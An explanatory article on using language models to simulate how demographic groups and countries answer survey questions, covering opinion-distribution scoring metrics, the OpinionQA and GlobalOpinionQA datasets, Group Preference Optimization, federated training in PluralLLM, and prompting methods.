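# Simulating group opinion with language models from a few survey answers

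## Group opinion distributions and how a simulated one is scored

A group opinion simulator is a model that predicts how a group of people would divide over the answers to a survey question. The user names the group, or supplies a few of its known answers to other questions, and gets back a percentage for each answer option. Pollsters have long estimated opinion in places they could not afford to survey, but the idea took its present form around 2022, when researchers began putting survey questions to large language models. These models learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing, much of which expresses people's opinions. This gives some reason to hope that a model could reproduce, say, the views of retired Republicans on gun laws without anyone surveying them. There is also plenty of reason to doubt it, and only a comparison with real answers can show whether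 the predictions are accurate.

In this literature, a *group* is any set of people whose answers researchers pool, such as a country, a party or an age band. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) also counts a single persona as a group. An *opinion distribution* is the share of a group that chooses each answer option to one question. A question with four options gives four non-negative numbers that add up to one. The simulator's output has the same form, so scoring it means measuring how far apart the two lists of numbers are.

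### From raw answers to shares

Suppose ten people answer a question whose four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all". One picks the first option, four pick the second, four pick the third, and one picks the fourth. Dividing each count by ten gives the distribution (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10).

That is all there is to it if the ten people stand for the group in the right proportions, which in a real survey they hardly ever do. Pollsters therefore give each respondent a weight. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write the general recipe as

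$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h \, F(h,q), \qquad \sum_{h \in G} w_h = 1$$

where F(h, q) is a list with a 1 at the option that person h chose for question q and 0 everywhere else, and w_h is that person's weight. With equal weights the formula is plain counting. Now suppose the one person who picked the top option belongs to a kind of household that the survey reached half as often as it should have. Doubling that person's weight repairs the imbalance, and the shares become 2/11, 4/11, 4/11 and 1/11, or roughly 0.18, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.09.

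Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) shows how this works in practice. Pew, a nonpartisan polling organisation, recruits a panel of US adults by post from randomly chosen addresses. Each panelist starts with a weight that reflects their chance of recruitment. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches outside figures for the population on age, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote and frequency of internet use, and trims the largest and smallest weights so that a few people don't have too much influence on the result. Weighting can only fix imbalances on these traits or others correlated with them, and the cumulative response rate, which counts everyone who declined at any stage, was 3% for the August 2026 survey. There is also sampling error, because chance affects who ends up in the sample. At 95% confidence, Pew's margin of error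 is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for all 5,166 respondents and 7.5 for the 252 born in 2001 or later. (Simple random samples of those sizes would give about 1.4 and 6.2; Pew's figures are larger because they allow for the weighting.) The "real" distribution for a small group is therefore imprecise. Two honest samples of the same young adults could easily differ by several points, and nobody should expect a simulator to match one sample more closely than the other sample does.

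### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most of the early work on simulated group opinion used one of two collections of survey results. Santurkar's team at Stanford built OpinionQA from 15 American Trends Panel polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and trust in science. It also has weighted answers for the US public and for 60 groups, each defined by a single trait such as region, age, income or religion. The answer options mostly have a natural order. The team reworded questions that depended on an earlier one, because a model would be given each question on its own.

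Later studies often use a subset that Santurkar's team first made for one of its own experiments, consisting of 500 questions on which the groups frequently disagree, and 22 groups. The 22 are Northeast and South; college graduates and people who did not finish high school; men and women; liberals, moderates and conservatives; people with family incomes over 100,000 dollars and under 30,000; Democrats and Republicans; Black, White, Asian and Hispanic respondents; and Protestants, Jews, Hindus, Muslims and atheists. These groups overlap heavily. For example, a Southern Protestant woman who votes Republican belongs to at least four of them. As a result, many of the groups' distributions are quite similar to one another and to the national one.

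GlobalOpinionQA, in which the groups are countries, comes from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic project that requires a sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country. The file Anthropic released lists the answer percentages on every question for each country that answered it. In the paper, a country's share for an option is the number of respondents who chose it divided by the number who answered, a formula that weights all respondents equally. Zhao's team used 2,554 of the questions and 14 of the 138 countries: Nigeria, Egypt, India, China, Japan, Germany, France, Spain, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand.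 Opinion differs much more between these countries than between overlapping groups within one electorate, so the collection is a harder test of whether a simulator has learned anything about the particular group it is simulating.

### The alignment score and its two distances

Scoring goes question by question. For each one, the evaluator turns the distance between the real distribution P and the simulated distribution S into a similarity between 0 and 1, then averages over the whole set of questions Q. The average is the *alignment score*:

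$$A(P,S;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{Sim}\big(P(q),S(q)\big)$$

Everything then depends on the choice of distance. For ordered answers, as in OpinionQA, the usual one is the Wasserstein distance. Think of the simulated shares as piles of earth standing on evenly spaced marks, one for each answer option. The distance is the least work that turns those piles into the real ones, where moving a share of 0.1 by one answer step costs 0.1. With the options numbered 1 to N there is a shortcut that needs no search for the cheapest plan. Add up each distribution from the left to get running totals, and sum the gaps between them:

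$$W(P,S) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| \sum_{i \le k} p_i - \sum_{i \le k} s_i \right|, \qquad \mathrm{Sim} = 1 - \frac{W(P,S)}{N-1}$$

The divisor N − 1 is the largest possible distance, which occurs when everyone in the real group is at one end of the scale and the simulation puts everyone at the other.

Santurkar's team explain the choice of Wasserstein distance with a simple case. In it, everyone in a group answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the neighbouring option, and another puts all of it on "not at all". Any measure that ignores the order of the options rates the two models as equally wrong, but the Wasserstein distance from the group's answers is 1 step for the first model and 3 steps for the second.

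Some options do not fit on the scale. The team leaves refusals out of the calculation and compares refusal rates separately. It places a hedging last option such as "neither good nor bad" at the average position of the others, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither" are at 1, 2 and 1.5. Applying this method requires sorting the options by position, multiplying each difference between the running totals by the distance to the next option, and dividing by the scale's actual span, which is 1 in this example rather than N − 1.

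Where the answers have no order (which of these countries is the greatest threat, for example), there are no steps to count, and both Durmus's and Zhao's teams use the Jensen-Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+S), \qquad J(P,S) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,M)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

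KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another; an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The similarity is 1 − J. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common. With natural logarithms, its maximum is about 0.83. The widely used Python library SciPy uses natural logarithms by default, so a Jensen-Shannon score quoted without its base is ambiguous. GlobalOpinionQA also contains many agree-to-disagree questions whose options have an order, which this distance ignores.

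For the same ten respondents, the real shares are (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10), and a simulator predicts (0, 0.50, 0.50, 0). The prediction has the correct centre but omits the extremes. The running totals are 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 for the real group and 0, 0.50, 1.00 for the simulated one. The gaps are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 answer steps, equivalent to moving a tenth of the simulated group one step outwards at each end. Dividing the distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.93.

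The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the real and simulated distributions with their average, which here is (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The real shares diverge from it by 0.064 and the simulated ones by 0.152. The mean of these divergences is 0.108, and the distance is its square root, about 0.33, which gives a similarity of 0.67. With natural logarithms, the distance would be 0.27 and the similarity 0.73. Because the same error scores 0.93 on one scale and 0.67 on the other, it makes no sense to compare scores on OpinionQA with scores on GlobalOpinionQA.

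It gets more awkward when a rival comes in that knows nothing whatever about the group and gives every option a quarter.

| Prediction | Wasserstein distance | Similarity | Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The simulator narrowly beats the blind guess on Wasserstein distance but loses on Jensen-Shannon distance, because the latter rises steeply when a prediction gives no share to an option that some people chose. Which result matters depends on whether the user cares more about roughly where opinion lies or about whether there is a minority at each end.

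The second row shows that a guess made with no knowledge of the group can score 0.90 on ordered questions, so an alignment score means little unless it is compared with the score of a uniform guess. Zhao's team made this comparison on OpinionQA for two language models that had no information about the group. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, scored about the same as the uniform guess, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored below it. Both distances also treat each question separately, so they miss how a person's answers to different questions are related.

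### What the first studies found

Hopes for the whole enterprise rest largely on *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to stand in for respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For every real respondent they wrote a short first-person life story out of that person's survey answers, with traits such as race, age, ideology and party, and had GPT-3 complete it with a vote for president. Taking the stories from a real sample was the important step. The people who write on the internet are no cross-section of the electorate, so a model's unprompted output reflects the wrong mix of people. If V is the vote and B the life story, the researchers took the mix of stories from the survey and asked the model only for the vote given the story:

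$$P(V) = \sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\, P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

This works as long as the model gets the vote right for each kind of person. It mostly did for presidential votes, with correlations between simulated and reported votes of 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. But the life story included the respondent's party, which largely predicts the vote in the United States. The fit was weak for independents, whose votes are much harder to predict from party. A presidential vote is probably among the easiest things for such a simulator to predict.

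Santurkar's team put all of OpinionQA to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, all from 2022 or earlier, at first without mentioning any group. To get a distribution of answers, they took the probability the model gave to each answer letter as the next piece of text and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. None of the models matched the US public well. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

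The fit also varied by group. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the newest model in the set, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with people who call themselves very conservative. It scored 0.72 with postgraduates and 0.68 with people who had not finished high school. OpenAI had tuned this model on human ratings of its answers. The older davinci, which had no such tuning, scored higher with all of these groups (between 0.77 and 0.80) and, if anything, fit the very conservative and less educated groups slightly better. Much of the tuned model's lower fit seems to come from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so it gave Joe Biden an approval rating that no real group of Democrats would.

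The smallest of the nine models, ada, which is surely also the least capable, had the best scores for all five ideological groups, from 0.79 to 0.82. The most likely explanation, shown in the table above, is that a weak model spreads its probability fairly evenly whatever the question, and an even spread is rarely very far from the true distribution.

The team tested whether telling a model which group to imitate made its answers closer to that group's. On the 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, they described the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a line of autobiography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models improved modestly, and by about the same amount for every group, so they still fitted the same groups worse than the others. The descriptions did not help ada, which is consistent with the explanation above. The scores overstate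 how well the method would work in practice, because for each question they count only the description that came closest to the real answers, and a user who doesn't have those answers can't make that choice.

Esin Durmus, who had also worked on OpinionQA, led the study that extended the question to other countries. Her team tested one Anthropic model, tuned on human feedback and a written set of principles. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers to the GlobalOpinionQA questions were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but the gap could still be large. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it in the surveys.

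Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. Asking how someone from a given country would respond worked better. Averaged over the questions, the answers were then closest to those of the country named, a better result than the American study would suggest. But answers to single questions could still be far off. With no country named, the model gave 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold. Told to answer as someone from Russia, it gave that view 73.9%. The prompt moved the model toward a stereotype and well past the actual population, turning an underestimate of 30 points into an overestimate of 43. It also left only 0.5% for "morally acceptable", the answer of 42.1% of Russians.

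In both studies, the model received only a label for the group, so the opinions it produced depended on what it associated with that label. Zhao and colleagues instead gave a small trained model some of the group's actual answers.

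## Training a small model to infer a group's opinions from a few answers

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a method by Zhao and colleagues, trains a small *preference model* to predict how strongly a group favours a given answer to a question. The user supplies a few of the group's answers, called the *few-shot context*, and doesn't need to name or describe the group.

The model learns to do this through *meta-training*. It trains on many groups whose answers are all known, each time with some of the answers hidden, and learns a general way to predict the hidden answers from the rest. It can then predict a new group's other answers from the few it is given, in a single pass and without retraining.

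### How GPO works

GPO starts from a set of survey questions and the share of each group that chose each answer. It joins the text of each question to each of its answer options, so a question with four options yields four pairs. Each group's shares for those four pairs add up to one. An ordinary language model turns each pair into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text. The embedding of the i-th pair is x_i, and the share of group g that chose that answer is y_i. The embeddings are the same for every group, so a builder can compute them once and store them.

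A language model produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and there are several ways to reduce these to one. Zhao's team got the best results by averaging the vectors of all the tokens. On the US data, this gave an alignment score of 0.946, compared with 0.903 for the last token's vector alone.

That is all the language model does. Its weights never change, and it never answers a survey question. The predictions come from a second network, a transformer, which is the type of network that language models also use. This one has only six layers and starts with no knowledge of the world. Training repeats five steps:

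1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Pick a context size m at random. In the experiments it lay between 10 and 100.
3. Split the group's n pairs at random into m context pairs and n − m target pairs, keeping all the options of a question on the same side.
4. Give the transformer the context pairs with their shares and the target pairs with a zero in place of each share, and have it predict the missing shares.
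5. Compare the predictions with the real shares, and adjust the transformer's weights to bring the two closer.

The quantity that training minimises is

$$\text{loss} = -\,\underset{g,\,m}{\text{average}}\;\sum_{i \in T} \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, C)$$

where T is the set of target pairs, C is the set of context pairs with their shares, and θ stands for the transformer's weights. The average runs over training groups and context sizes. In words, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the shares that the group really had. If p is a normal density of fixed width, minimising the loss comes to the same thing as minimising the squared error of the predicted shares.

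The sum in the formula assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the context is known, the prediction for one target pair does not depend on any other target pair. Real opinions are linked, however. A group that turns out to be unusually strict about abortion is probably strict about euthanasia too, so a model could use its prediction for the first question when predicting the second. Zhao's team tried versions that allow for such links and found no noticeable improvement. This is not very surprising, because a predicted answer contains no information that was not already in the context.

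GPO treats the context as a set, so it shouldn't matter whether the user lists the question on guns before or after the one on taxes. It therefore leaves out the *positional encodings* that ordinary transformers use to mark each token's place in a sequence. Without positions, the network couldn't match shares to answers if they were separate tokens, so GPO joins each embedding and its share into a single token.

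An *attention mask* controls which tokens each token can use. Context tokens attend to one another, and target tokens attend only to context tokens. As a result, predictions don't change when the context is reordered or more target questions are added. Zhao's team compared this design with a standard transformer that has positional encodings and predicts the targets in sequence, each from those before it. GPO scored between 0.798 and 0.820, depending on how many groups it trained on, and the standard transformer scored between 0.772 and 0.782.

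The design comes from *transformer neural processes*, a family of models that *In-Context In-Context Learning with Transformer Neural Processes* (Ashman, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) describes in general terms. Such a model trains on many datasets and learns to predict unobserved points from any set of observed ones. In GPO, each group is one dataset. Ashman and colleagues point out that when the datasets come from a mixture of sources, the model learns to predict for the mixture as a whole. The choice of training groups therefore matters even when GPO predicts the opinions of a group outside the training set. With very little context, the best available prediction is something like the average of the training groups, and each further answer moves the prediction toward the new group.

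The last step is a *softmax* within each question, which turns the scores s for its options into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\hat{P}_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The softmax has to be applied during training, so that the network learns to output scores that give the right shares. Someone rebuilding the method could miss this, because the loss above applies to single pairs and Zhao's team mention the softmax only when they describe the survey data. If a builder trained the network to output raw shares and applied the softmax afterwards, a perfect prediction of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) would become roughly (0.46, 0.28, 0.25), and no answer to a four-option question could ever get more than 48%.

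### A toy case

Suppose a user knows how a group answered three questions and wants a prediction for a fourth.

| Question | Role | Options and shares | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should gun laws be stricter? | context | yes 0.70, no 0.30 | 2 |
| How big a threat is climate change? | context | major 0.60, minor 0.25, none 0.15 | 3 |
| How much do you trust scientists? | context | a lot 0.45, some 0.40, little 0.15 | 3 |
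| What should happen to taxes on the rich? | target | raise, keep, lower: all blank | 3 |

The transformer receives eight context tokens with shares and three target tokens without. Each target token draws on all eight context tokens but not on the other targets. If the network outputs scores of 1.1 for "raise", 0.3 for "keep" and −0.8 for "lower", the softmax turns them into 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. If the group's real shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the similarity for ordered answers is 0.96. A uniform guess would get 0.78.

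The network can give "raise" the highest score by using relationships between questions that it learned from other groups. Suppose it had trained on only two groups. In the first, 80% wanted stricter gun laws and 70% wanted higher taxes on the rich. In the second, the figures were 40% and 30%. The new group's 70% on guns is three quarters of the way from the second group's figure to the first's, and the same point on taxes is 60%. Nobody programs this rule into GPO, but a network that had learned something like it would have a low loss. With many groups and questions, the network can combine many such relationships at once.

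Zhao's team claim that the method works with 15 or 20 "context samples", but it is unclear whether a sample is a question or a question-answer pair. The user in the toy example has supplied three answered questions, which make eight pairs. In their main text, the team use m for the number of pairs. Their appendix, however, describes the context for the rival prompting and fine-tuning methods as m *questions* with their answer shares, and the team gave every method the same number of samples. In the code, which Zhao, Dang and Grover released as *Group Preference Optimization (GPO)*, the corresponding setting for the prompting baseline is "eval_n_ctx_qs", where "qs" presumably stands for "questions". A random number of pairs would also often include only some of a question's answer options, which the method rules out. So 15 samples almost certainly means 15 questions, or about 60 pairs if each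 has four options. If it meant 15 pairs, GPO would be working from only about four questions.

### Results with the models of 2023

Zhao's team took embeddings from Alpaca-7B and Llama 2 13B Chat. They used the 22 US groups from OpinionQA and the 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, meta-training on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and testing on the rest. The context contained 15 questions with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2.

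The rival methods differed in what they had to go on:

| Method | Information about the test group | Uses other groups' answers | Retrains the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | a label or description | no | no |
| Few-shot prompt | the context answers | no | no |
| Fine-tuning per group | the context answers | no | yes, for every group |
| Reward model per group | the context answers | no | yes, for every group |
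| In-context fine-tuning | the context answers | yes | yes, once |
| GPO | the context answers | yes | no |

On the US groups, GPO beat the second-best method, in-context fine-tuning, by 7.1% on average across both language models and all three splits. With Alpaca's embeddings, its alignment score rose from 0.920 to 0.926 to 0.946 as the share of groups used for training increased. On the countries, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. Scores for countries were lower, as expected, because countries differ more than the US groups do and the distance measure is harsher.

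In-context fine-tuning is the fair comparison for GPO because it is the only rival method that also learned from the other groups' answers. It trains the language model itself to answer a question when the prompt contains a group's answers to other questions. This took about 4.7 times as long as training GPO on the same graphics card. Fifteen questions from a single group are very little data for fine-tuning a whole language model. This fine-tuning improved on prompting, but the reward model (a language model with an added output that predicts the share for each answer) did worse, and Zhao's team suspect overfitting.

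On OpinionQA, putting the group's answers into the prompt of a language model that had not been trained for this task led to a lower alignment score than giving the same model no information about the group. The team guesses that the prompts were too unlike the text these models had trained on. If so, the result is weak evidence of how newer models would do with the same examples.

In another experiment, the team varied the amount of context for one country, Nigeria, using Llama 2's embeddings. GPO's score rose clearly with fewer than 10 samples. In-context fine-tuning adapted better than plain prompting but stayed below GPO, and the methods that train on one group at a time improved slowly. Results for more countries would be useful, since this experiment comes closest in the study to showing how many survey questions a user has to pay for.

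Counterintuitively, adding a description of the group to each token lowered GPO's scores on the US groups from 0.920, 0.926 and 0.946 to 0.900, 0.916 and 0.926. This is probably because the small transformer has no knowledge of the world. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about Hindus, but a network trained on 18 groups or fewer can't learn what an unfamiliar label implies, so GPO gets its information about a new group only from the answers.

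The team also tried to predict individuals' answers, aiming for *individual fidelity*, meaning agreement between each simulated respondent and the real person. They drew 100 people from each of the 15 Pew surveys in OpinionQA, with 30 answers per person, and used 12 as context and 18 as targets. Since a person picks only one option, they counted how often the option with the highest predicted score was the one the person had chosen. GPO trained on 40% of the people and did better than the other methods on the remaining 60%, across all 15 topics. The team ran the per-person fine-tuning methods on the gun survey only, because training a separate language model for each of about a thousand people would have taken too much computation.

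### Retests on individual users

Several teams have since tested GPO with newer language models on a different task: predicting which of two chatbot replies a particular user would prefer, given some of that user's earlier choices. Zhao's team had sketched this use in an appendix but had not tried it.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested GPO on real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge pairs of anonymous chatbots, and PRISM, which has participants from many countries and focuses on controversial subjects. With three sizes of Llama 3 model, GPO picked the reply the user preferred 53.9% to 58.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. On PRISM users, it did slightly better than a language model that judged the replies with no information about the user. On Chatbot Arena users,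 the margins of error, about four points either way, were too wide to show a difference. Only 23 Chatbot Arena users were available for training, so GPO had little data to learn from.

In tests on the same two sources in *P-GenRM* (2026), GPO reached 57% to 59%, and a fine-tuned reward model reached 63% to 71%. The newest results are also the lowest. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPO's accuracy was 50% to 57% with two very small language models on three sets of artificial users. The paper's own method, which adjusts some of the model's weights to each user's choices, reached 61% to 75% on the same data, so the choices contained useful information that GPO mostly failed to capture.

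These results are weaker evidence against GPO as a simulator of group opinion than they appear, because almost everything about the task is different. One person's choice between two long replies is much noisier than the share of a country that picks "agree". More importantly, chatbot users mostly write their own prompts, so the model has rarely seen the prompts it is tested on, whereas in the survey experiments it had trained on other groups' answers to the same questions.

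### PluralLLM: training without pooling the answers

Training GPO requires all the groups' answers to be in one place. Published polls can easily be combined this way, but hospitals or companies that have surveyed their own patients or customers may be unable to share the results. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains the same predictor by *federated learning*, in which the data stay where they are and only the model is sent back and forth.

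Each training group acts as a client with its own copy of the transformer. In every round, each client trains its copy on its own answers and sends the resulting weights to a central server. The server averages them and sends the average back for the next round. The averaging rule, known as FedAvg, is

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{g} p_g\,\theta_g^{t}, \qquad p_g = \frac{|D_g|}{\sum_{g'} |D_{g'}|}$$

where |D_g| is the number of question-answer pairs that group g holds. Groups with more data therefore have more influence on the shared model.

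Srewa and colleagues used the same countries as Zhao's team, trained on 60% of them, and again took the embeddings from Alpaca-7B. They ran the federated version for 1,300 rounds and ordinary GPO for 1,300 epochs, where an epoch is one pass over all the training groups. The federated version converged at round 634 and ordinary GPO at epoch 1,180, so the team describes the federated version as 46% faster. Its alignment score on the held-out countries was also about 4% higher.

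A round involves more training than an epoch, though, because every client trains for six local epochs in each round. By round 634, each group had trained for about 3,800 local epochs, more than three times as many as in ordinary training. The saving is therefore in rounds of communication, not in the amount of training. The extra training may also explain some of the gain in alignment, and checking this would require a comparison at equal numbers of local epochs.

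The team also checked whether federated training leaves some groups worse off than others. Their *fairness index* starts from the alignment score of each of the K held-out groups. It takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these scores and computes

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}, \qquad \mathrm{FI} = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{CoV}^2}$$

The index is 1 when all groups have the same score and falls as the scores spread out. It was close to 1 for both versions, and federated training raised it by only 0.04% on average before convergence.

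An index close to 1 is weak evidence of fairness. If four groups score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.173, and the index is 0.955, even though the simulator does much worse for one group than for the others. The index is also exactly 1 if every group scores 0.3. A user who cares about a particular minority should check that group's score, or at least the lowest group score.

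The fairness index also depends on how the score is defined. Zhao's team subtract the distance from 1, but the formula printed in *PluralLLM* defines the alignment score as the average Jensen-Shannon distance itself, for which lower is better. The formula is presumably missing a "1 −", because the rest of the paper treats higher scores as better. In the four-group example, using the distances (0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5) instead of the scores would lower the fairness index from 0.955 to 0.57.

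*APPA* (2026), a later paper by the same team, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, uses the predictor to supply a reward signal for training other language models. Its explicit formula for the score subtracts the Jensen-Shannon *divergence*, which is the square of the distance. The prediction for the ten respondents that scored 0.67 with the distance would score 0.89 with the divergence. Alignment scores from different papers can therefore differ a lot for the same predictions.

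Averaging can also favor the majority, a weakness that is hard to detect with only eight or so training countries. In the experiments in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), clients often had opposite preferences about the same pair of chatbot replies. A single averaged model was a good starting point for all of them when the opposing camps were equal in size. When one camp was larger, the averaged model favored that camp's preferences, and a little local training was not enough to correct this for the minority clients. PluralLLM does no local training for a new group and relies on the few-shot context instead. If most of its clients were rich Western countries, its predictions would probably lean toward those countries' opinions, especially when the context is short.

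Keeping the raw answers with the client gives some privacy, but Srewa and colleagues note that an adversary may be able to infer sensitive information from shared model weights.

### How far the predictor generalises

Both teams describe their predictor as able to adapt to unseen groups. The groups in their tests were new to the model, but it had learned during training how other groups answered the same questions. When most groups roughly agree on a question, those answers provide most of the information needed to predict a new group's answer.

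In the toy case, the two training groups might split over taxes as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), which average to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). This average uses no information about the new group, yet its similarity to the group's real answers is 0.925, not far below the trained model's 0.96. Zhao's team compared GPO with a uniform guess but not with the average of the training groups. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of GPO's score comes from the 15 answers and how much from what people in general think. The comparison takes little work, and anyone building such a predictor should run it first.

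*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), a study of fine-tuned language models, includes a baseline of this kind. The average of the training countries did substantially worse than the fine-tuned models. But the baseline used a uniform guess whenever a question was new, so this result does not show how it would do on GPO's task, where no question is new.

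A stricter test would hold back questions as well as groups. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the questions of GlobalOpinionQA so that no training question appeared in the test for any country. They did not test GPO, but they did test a language model fine-tuned on the training questions. Compared with a prompt that only named the country, fine-tuning cut the average Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.327 to 0.217 with Mistral-7B as the base model, but raised it from 0.394 to 0.539 with Qwen2.5-7B. Good results on familiar questions therefore don't guarantee good results on new ones. This matters for GPO because many users would want to ask something that no pollster has asked before. In *APPA*, Srewa's team trained a separate predictor for each of the two survey collections, so their work does not show whether a predictor trained on Pew's American questions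 would be useful for the global ones.

Another problem is that the US groups overlap. If Republicans are in the test set and conservatives are in the training set, the model has trained on answers that many of the same respondents gave to the same questions. The countries don't overlap, which makes them the better test, but there are only 14. Training on 80% leaves about three for testing, and the result depends heavily on which three are chosen.

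A predictor can also score well on average but fail to tell groups apart. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, trained a linear predictor on the activations of one small component inside Mistral-7B while the model processed descriptions of groups such as Asian Hindus or young Democrats. Its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the language model's own answers were. Yet on any given question, it could barely rank the groups by how much they favoured an answer. Such a predictor would be little help to a user who wants to know whether young or old voters are keener on a policy.

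Wang and colleagues tested whether models that read a user's earlier choices as text use them to make predictions. They reversed every choice, so that the user appeared to have the opposite tastes, and 86% of the predictions that had been right stayed the same. A builder could adapt this test to GPO by swapping one group's context answers for another's and checking whether the predictions change to match. Zhao's team give examples in which they do, but too few to show how often this happens. On a question about climate change, for instance, GPO predicted a larger share for the most concerned answer when the context came from Hindus.

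Zhao's team acknowledge that all of their questions are multiple-choice and all of the text is in English, including questions that people in Egypt or Japan answered in their own languages. They expect that the language of the questions could significantly affect the scores. They also suggest starting the transformer from a pretrained language model, which might give it the world knowledge it lacks and help it with unfamiliar groups and questions.

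## Prompting a language model for a group's answers

A language model has knowledge of the world that GPO's small transformer lacks, and a user can draw on it by prompting, without any training. The result depends on what information about the group the user puts in the prompt and how they turn the model's output into an opinion distribution.

A prompt with no information about the group produces the same prediction for every group. A *persona prompt* has the model answer as a person with stated traits or as a member of a named group. A few-shot prompt also includes the group's real answer percentages on some related questions.

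The method of getting a group's answers from the model is called *elicitation*. Santurkar's team used *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. Other researchers have the model answer many times, often with a different persona each time, and count the answers. A user can also ask the model for a table of percentages.

The systematic comparison of these options began with *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024). Crowd workers did the same task as the models, and one example from their instructions, about Americans aged 18 to 29, goes roughly like this:

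> Here is how Gen Z answered some related questions.
>
> How much have you heard about driverless vehicles? A lot 69%, a little 17%, nothing 13%.
>
> Would they mean much less traffic in big cities? Likely 65%, not likely 35%.
>
> Would many professional drivers lose their jobs? Likely 78%, not likely 22%.
>
> Now estimate Gen Z's answers to a new question. If driverless vehicles become common, will road deaths and injuries go down, go up or stay about the same? Give a percentage for each option.

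The real prompts had five related questions. The team took the ten questions with the most similar text embeddings and kept the five with the most distinctive answers, so that a model couldn't score well by copying the answer to a near-duplicate. A user who wants the best estimate has no reason to leave out near-duplicates, so the benchmark may understate how well few-shot prompts can work.

### Describing opinion and acting it out

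Meister and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 100 contentious OpinionQA questions, 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions and a new survey in which 346 Americans rated how likely they were to read various books. They scored the predictions by *total variation distance*:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - s_k|$$

This is the share of the simulated group that would have to switch answers to match the real one. It ignores the order of the options, and lower is better. Averaged over the three surveys and over persona and few-shot prompts, the results were:

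| Read-out | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Stated table of percentages | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| 30 simulated answers in one reply | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Uniform guess | 0.36 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46 to 0.55 |

Token probabilities did worse than the uniform guess, partly because of the overconfidence that Santurkar's team had already seen. GPT-4 scored 0.55 with token probabilities and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Much of the early pessimism about simulated opinion was based on results from token probabilities.

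The models were also more accurate when asked to describe a group's opinion in a table than when asked for 30 answers. Asking for answers raised the distance from the true distribution by 9% to 44%, depending on the model. Part of this increase is sampling noise, since even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it.

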